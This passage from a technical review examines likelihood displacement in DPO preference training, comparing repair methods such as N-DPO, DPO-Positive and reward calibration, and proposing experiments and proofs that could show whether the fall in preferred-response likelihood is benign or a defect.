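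Filtering also discards most of the data, and Chen and colleagues argue that the discarded pairs may still contain useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which ones raise the preferred response's likelihood and lower the dispreferred one's. It combines the results into an update, so the model can learn from pairs of similar responses without following the DPO gradient on them.

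### Evidence that displacement is often benign

Razin and colleagues point out that developers have used DPO and related methods to improve instruction following and benchmark results in models such as Zephyr, Tülu 2, Mixtral and Llama 3. They infer that displacement "may often be benign" in such settings and so may need no remedy.

The success of models trained with DPO is only limited evidence that the fall is harmless. Llama 3's developers added an SFT term partly to stop the fall, so that model's success doesn't show that the fall does no harm. A good final model also shows only that the benefits of training outweighed any damage, and the model might have been better without displacement.

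Direct comparisons between DPO and the repairs are more informative. Im and colleagues trained three models for one pass over UltraFeedback. Each cell of the table below gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, followed by the average change, in points, on seven multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
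|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2 / – | 18.8 / – | 4.5 / – |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.2 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

Plain DPO beat both DPO with an added SFT term and DPO-Positive on AlpacaEval 2 with all three models, so making preferred responses more likely does not guarantee better answers to open-ended requests. But plain DPO lowered the average benchmark score of every model, while DPO-Positive raised it. As in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the harm appeared mainly on tasks with few right answers.

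The SFT term worked especially badly for Llama, whose win rate dropped from 18.8% to 4.1%. The dataset may be part of the reason, since most of UltraFeedback's preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In this case, some loss of probability for the preferred responses may be desirable.

N-DPO, the method Im and colleagues propose, did better than plain DPO on both measures for all three models. It divides each response's log probability by its length and penalizes changes in the pair's combined probability, calculated from these per-token averages. For Llama, this kept the preferred responses at about their original likelihood. The result suggests that some of DPO's harm is avoidable, and that holding the pair's combined probability steady works better than raising the preferred response's likelihood. Part of the gain may come from the length adjustment, although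 removing only the penalty also made the AlpacaEval results worse.

The downward push on dispreferred responses, which contributes to displacement, may itself be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied how it shapes a model's eventual answers. They first trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to prompts outside the training data. They then returned to earlier points in training and asked whether a step using only the upward push, or only the downward push, would have made those answers more likely. To estimate this, they used the inner product

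$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$$

where 𝓛_end is an SFT loss on the final answers and 𝓛 is the part of the DPO loss under study. A positive δ means that a small step on that part moves the model towards its final answers.

They ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. On new prompts from the same source, the upward push moved Pythia towards its final answers, and the downward push had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a different dataset with similar requests, the upward push at first did more to move Pythia towards its final answers. Later in training, the downward push moved Pythia towards those answers, while the upward push worked against them. Qwen showed a similar switch on HH-RLHF.

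Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT to related but unfamiliar tasks. If so, a repair that weakens this push, such as DPO-Shift, could prevent displacement but also reduce generalization somewhat. But the final answers are the ones the model ended up giving, and they may not be good. The study shows what moved the model, but as the researchers acknowledge, the contrast between the two kinds of prompt does not by itself indicate better or worse performance. The study also does not establish that preferred responses must lose probability for the downward push to be useful.

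### Lost abilities with and without a fall

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) gives a practical reason to watch for the fall. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests, such as changing an airline booking. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found where they diverged. The successful attempt's action at that point became the preferred response and the failed attempt's action became the dispreferred one, which gave 161 pairs. The best of 16 DPO configurations raised the agent's average reward on 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355.

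The table shows three of those configurations. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response had the higher implicit reward.

| Result | β | Learning rate | Steps | Preferred response's reward | Reward margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 |
| Overfitted | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 |
| Forgot earlier abilities | 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 |

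The most damaged model had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, so choosing a checkpoint by either measure would have been a mistake. Tang found that, across the 16 configurations, a positive reward for the preferred response was the most useful sign of a healthy checkpoint. This is plausible for tool use, where an agent often needs one particular action and the alternatives may fail.

This doesn't show that the fall caused the damage. The improved and overfitted models differ only in how long they trained, and extra training can both lower the preferred response's probability and harm the model in other ways. DPO's declining win rates in the comparison with SquaredPO are ambiguous for the same reason, since the damage there also grew with more training. Tang tested one model on one benchmark, and the training pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. The study therefore supports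 using the preferred response's reward as a warning sign, but it can't establish that keeping this reward positive would have protected the agent.

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan shows that a model can lose abilities even when the preferred response's reward stays almost constant. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs related to company filings, using length-normalized DPO with an SFT term. At the checkpoints, the preferred response's reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while the dispreferred response's fell to −14.2. This fall accounted for at least 96% of the margin.

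Yuan tested the model on three tasks before and after training, with eight runs. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 |
| Writing a tool call in a set format | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 |

On the sorting task, the model sometimes invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" instead of choosing one of the five. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, and none had the short format this task requires. Yuan suggests that this mismatch may explain which abilities suffered, but three tasks are too few to establish that. The size of the margin does not fully explain the harm either, because sorting accuracy had already dropped to 58.7% when the margin was about 3 and recovered slightly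 as the margin grew to nearly 7.

The result shows that a model can lose much of its ability without a lasting fall in the probability of preferred training responses. However, correct answers to the test questions became less likely, with log probability falling by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting. An SFT term can thus maintain the probability of the preferred responses while good answers to other prompts become less likely, and the usual plots of chosen rewards would not show this.

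Even these falls are only a rough guide to the damage. Correct tool calls lost almost as much log probability per token as correct labels in the sorting task, but accuracy dropped by 3.5 points on tool calls and 30 points on sorting. Part of this mismatch may come from the measurements, because Yuan took the log probabilities from a full-precision version of the model and the accuracy scores from a compressed one. In the compressed version, the falls measured from step 20 were 0.22 for tool calls and 1.59 for sorting.

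The cause of the lost accuracy remains open. Yuan did not run the same training without the SFT term, so the term may have limited the drop in accuracy or added to it. Lowering the probability of dispreferred responses could have caused the drop. So could raising the probability of preferred responses or adding the SFT term, since both train the model towards the long answers that most of the pairs favoured.

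## What evidence each side would need

In most studies of displacement, including Yuan's experiment, it is hard to isolate the causes or effects. The theories mostly describe a single small training step. In their study of the downward push, Wang and colleagues warn against extrapolating such local effects to a whole run, because the two pushes can swap roles during training.

Experiments cover whole training runs, but mostly on one or two datasets and on models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Gradient-Gated DPO*, for example, shows the log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses falling in Pythia-410M on a single dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* lists its reliance on one main model, one main dataset and LoRA training among its limitations. Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones, since SimPO went from worst to best in Li's comparison as model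 size increased.

Five tests would help settle the dispute. Their designs are inferred from the arguments so far, not taken from published protocols, although several studies have run parts of them.

### Splitting the fall into a required part and an excess

With a handful of possible responses and a known reward, a researcher can compute the RLHF optimum π\* exactly. The change in the average log probability of preferred responses then splits into two parts:

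$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]}_{\text{observed}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]}_{\text{required by the optimum}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi^*}\right]}_{\text{excess}}$$

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimum requires a change of −0.092 if the preferred responses have the same distribution as the reference model's. If training produces a change of −1.5, about 1.41 of the fall is excess. The table shows two trained models with that result, and its last column shows how far each model is below the best possible value of the RLHF objective, with β = 1.

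| Policy | A | B | C | Average log ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.092 | 0 |
| Overshoots towards A | 0.979 | 0.0198 | 0.0012 | −1.50 | 0.28 |
| Moves to C | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.915 | −1.50 | 1.84 |

Both models have the same excess, but one nearly always gives the best response and the other usually gives the worst. Researchers should report the average reward as well, because the excess only measures how far a trained model's probabilities for preferred responses are from the optimum's.

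If likelihood falls about as far as the optimum requires, at several values of β and at normal stopping points, that would favour the view that the fall is expected. A much larger fall would favour the view that it is a defect, and the clearest evidence for a defect would be a fall where the optimum requires a rise.

The same set-up could show where the excess comes from. If the preference probabilities are exact, the comparisons link all responses, and each response has its own parameter, there should be no excess once training converges. Researchers could then switch to one label per pair, or to shared parameters, and measure how much excess each change adds. They could also check whether a reference model that ranks a pair badly creates an excess, as Yang and colleagues' argument implies.

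Several studies have compared the optima of DPO and RLHF without tracking training. Gopalan and colleagues set aside gradient steps to study the policy that minimises the DPO loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) uses three responses with known rewards, and in one example DPO leaves a restricted model unchanged while RLHF improves it. DPO can therefore also change a model too little. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses two equally likely responses and finds that the two methods share an optimum unless the policy is constrained. But if only two responses exist, they can't both lose probability, so a test of displacement needs at least three. A brief search found no study that reports how much of the fall in probability is required and how much is excess.

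The split may also be possible for real language models. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the average reward gained at the RLHF optimum is

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

In the three-response example, this is 0.092 + 0.085 = 0.177, where 0.092 is the fall that the KL identity requires. Scoring samples from the starting model gives an estimate of the gain without any training. The same samples could also be used to estimate log *Z*(*x*). The required change is then the average of *r*/β over preferred responses, minus log *Z*(*x*).

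Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt to estimate the reward gain, but more when β was small. A sample that is too small tends to miss rare responses with high rewards, which makes log *Z*(*x*) look too low. The required fall would then look too small and the excess too large, which would bias the test against DPO.

### Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

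The KL argument would apply equally to reinforcement learning, so comparing the two methods could show whether DPO causes an unusually large fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. A researcher would train a reward model on DPO's preference pairs, run reinforcement learning from the same reference model, and compare checkpoints from both methods that have equal KL divergence from that model.

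If the checkpoints have equal KL(π_ref‖π), the identity guarantees the same average fall in log-probability over the reference model's responses, whatever the method. The researcher should instead match KL(π‖π_ref), which RLHF penalizes. Similar falls would then suggest that the fall normally accompanies a move towards higher reward. A much larger fall under DPO, without a higher reward, would point to a defect in DPO.

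Best-of-*N* sampling is a benchmark that needs no training. It draws *N* responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest possible reward at every KL divergence they tested.

The effect of best-of-*N* sampling on preferred responses can be calculated by assuming that no two responses have the same reward, that no single response is likely enough to be drawn twice, and that each preferred response is the better of two samples from the reference model. Under these assumptions, best-of-*N* has a KL divergence of ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* from the reference model, and changes the average log probability of preferred responses by ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/2.

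| *N* | KL(π‖π_ref) | Change for preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 1.40 | −2.20 |
| 100 | 3.62 | −44.9 |

Best-of-100 sampling, a nearly optimal method, can lower the average log probability of preferred responses by 45 with a divergence of only 3.6 from the reference model. This fall is benign because the best of 100 samples is usually much better than a preferred response, which is only the better of two. Best-of-*N* lowers the probability of poor responses especially sharply, but the exact RLHF optimum at the same divergence would still produce a fall of about 29 if rewards were evenly spread. A large fall alone is therefore weak evidence of a defect.

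Existing comparisons measure reward rather than the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs on film reviews. DPO gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, ahead of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO used the true reward. After searching extensively for good settings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested summarization with Pythia-1B and safety training with Zephyr-7B. DPO, PPO and GRPO all earned much less reward than the theoretical limit at every KL divergence tested.

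These results are compatible, since DPO can beat PPO and still be far from the limit. But if a trained model is far from any RLHF optimum, the optimum can't justify the whole fall in the probability of preferred responses. The 2026 comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because DPO learned directly from the preference data and not from the reward model that scored its outputs. A brief search found no study that compares the log probabilities of preferred responses under DPO and reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence.

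Wang and colleagues compared how the downward push works in the different methods. Late in DPO training on unfamiliar prompts, it steadily moved the model towards its final answers. In PPO and GRPO, it offset the upward push without this steady movement. This suggests that the methods train differently, but it doesn't show which one lowers the likelihood of preferred responses most.

### Separating SFT, similarity and on-policy data

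Three explanations of the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood each focus on a different condition: earlier SFT on those responses, similarity between the preferred and dispreferred responses, and dispreferred responses that the model would rarely write. An experiment could test all eight combinations of SFT or no SFT, similar or dissimilar pairs, and on-policy or off-policy data. Response lengths, learning rate and number of steps would stay the same.

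If the KL argument explains most of the fall in likelihood, SFT should make the biggest difference, especially on held-out responses. If entanglement explains most of it, the fall should be larger for similar pairs, with or without SFT. If squeezing does, the fall should be larger for off-policy pairs, even when similarity is equal. Falls in all eight combinations would be strong evidence that the problem is hard to avoid with DPO, while clear rises in some would show that developers can avoid it through their choice of data or starting model.

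No study covered so far has run all eight. Rafailov and colleagues varied SFT. Razin and colleagues varied similarity and on-policy data, but in separate experiments that also changed other conditions, such as response length and learning rate.

The conditions are also hard to vary independently, because SFT changes both the model's hidden embeddings and the responses it writes. Researchers would have to measure similarity again after SFT and choose pairs that are either similar under both starting models or dissimilar under both.

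The number of pairs in a training step also matters. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the dispreferred one. When a step used many pairs, many preferred responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one affect another.

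The theorem predicts that a response gains probability when it wins more often in the data than the model expects, so a preferred response that appears in only one pair should always become more likely. But the formula for the update contains only the response's own gradient and leaves out the effects of other responses, which this experiment needs to measure.

### Comparing repairs fairly

A fair comparison gives every method the same tuning budget, chooses settings on validation data, and then retrains with new random seeds. Using the same settings for every method is not enough, because settings that work well for one loss may work badly for another. Li, for example, used β = 0.1 throughout the 20-variant comparison.

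Tuning can change the conclusion of a comparison between DPO and other methods. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO had average scores within 0.05 points of each other at their best settings. DPO's performance dropped sharply away from those settings, so a poorly tuned DPO baseline can make a new method look better than it is. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) found that, after tuning in a common framework, the alternatives it tested did about as well as DPO or worse.

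*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair called reward calibration, which rebalances how strongly training pushes up the likelihood of preferred responses and pushes down that of rejected ones. Adding it to DPO raised Mistral-7B's average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 44.8 to 45.3. All methods used the same learning rate at each model size.

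The large Mistral gain probably reflects an unusually bad DPO run. SimPO scored 36.4 on the same model even without calibration. The DPO model also had the same scores on three of the six benchmarks as a model that was trained with another method, DDRO, and scored zero on both mathematics tests. A tuned DPO baseline would show how much of the gain remains.

A study needs several seeds because the differences between methods are often small. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, takes about 17 runs per method, and more if the study compares many methods, whereas Li used five.

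The comparison should also track which responses gain the lost probability. For problems with checkable answers, researchers could sample 100 answers per prompt before and after training and compare the share that are correct.

The checker must recognise correct answers in any format. One of Li's starting models scored 10.7% on GSM8K under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking, so a change in format could look like a change in ability. The choice of task also matters, since five training methods at 1.5 billion parameters differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

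The repair view would gain strong support if a tuned repair produced more correct answers than tuned DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and if the probability that preferred responses lost under DPO went to wrong answers. The divergence needs to match because a repair could otherwise do better just by changing the model less. If tuned DPO did equally well while its preferred responses lost probability, there would be little reason to prevent that decline.

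### Conditions that would guarantee no fall

Only a proof could guarantee that displacement won't happen, since experiments can only show when it has. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* gives a necessary condition for preventing displacement, but not a sufficient one, which it describes as an important direction for future work.

Chen and colleagues have a sufficient condition for a single moment in training. Let *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ be the weights that a loss puts on the upward and downward pushes, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two responses' gradients, *a* and *b*. If ρ is positive, the preferred response does not fall and the dispreferred one does not rise when

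$$\rho\,\frac{\|b\|}{\|a\|}\;\le\;\frac{w^+}{w^-}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|b\|}{\|a\|}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example with ‖*a*‖² = 4, ‖*b*‖² = 9 and ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses become less likely. Reward calibration targets the middle of the band, here 1.5. A small step would then change the preferred response by +0.82 and the dispreferred one by −1.22, compared with −1 and −4 under DPO.

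The band does not guarantee the outcome of a whole run, because the gradients change at every step and a model may leave the band. Chen and colleagues also analyse one pair at a time and use smoothed estimates of the gradients in practice. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives conditions from gradient lengths, but these conditions also do not ensure that the preferred response becomes more likely.

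The condition extends naturally to many pairs. If *c*_j is the weight DPO puts on pair *j*, then under gradient descent with very small steps, the preferred response in pair *i* does not fall as long as

$$\sum_j c_j\,\langle a_i,\;a_j-b_j\rangle\;\ge\;0$$

If this holds throughout training, the preferred response can't end up less likely than it started. Researchers could check the sum during a run, but a useful theorem would predict its sign from the starting model and the data. The theorem would also have to cover ordinary step sizes and optimizers that rescale gradients.

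A proof that unmodified DPO raises the likelihood of preferred responses under realistic conditions would show that likelihood displacement is avoidable without changing the loss. The proof couldn't cover a starting model in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has left that likelihood no room to rise, so it would have to specify how much room SFT must leave. A proof that ordinary SFT leaves too little room would support the view that displacement is expected.
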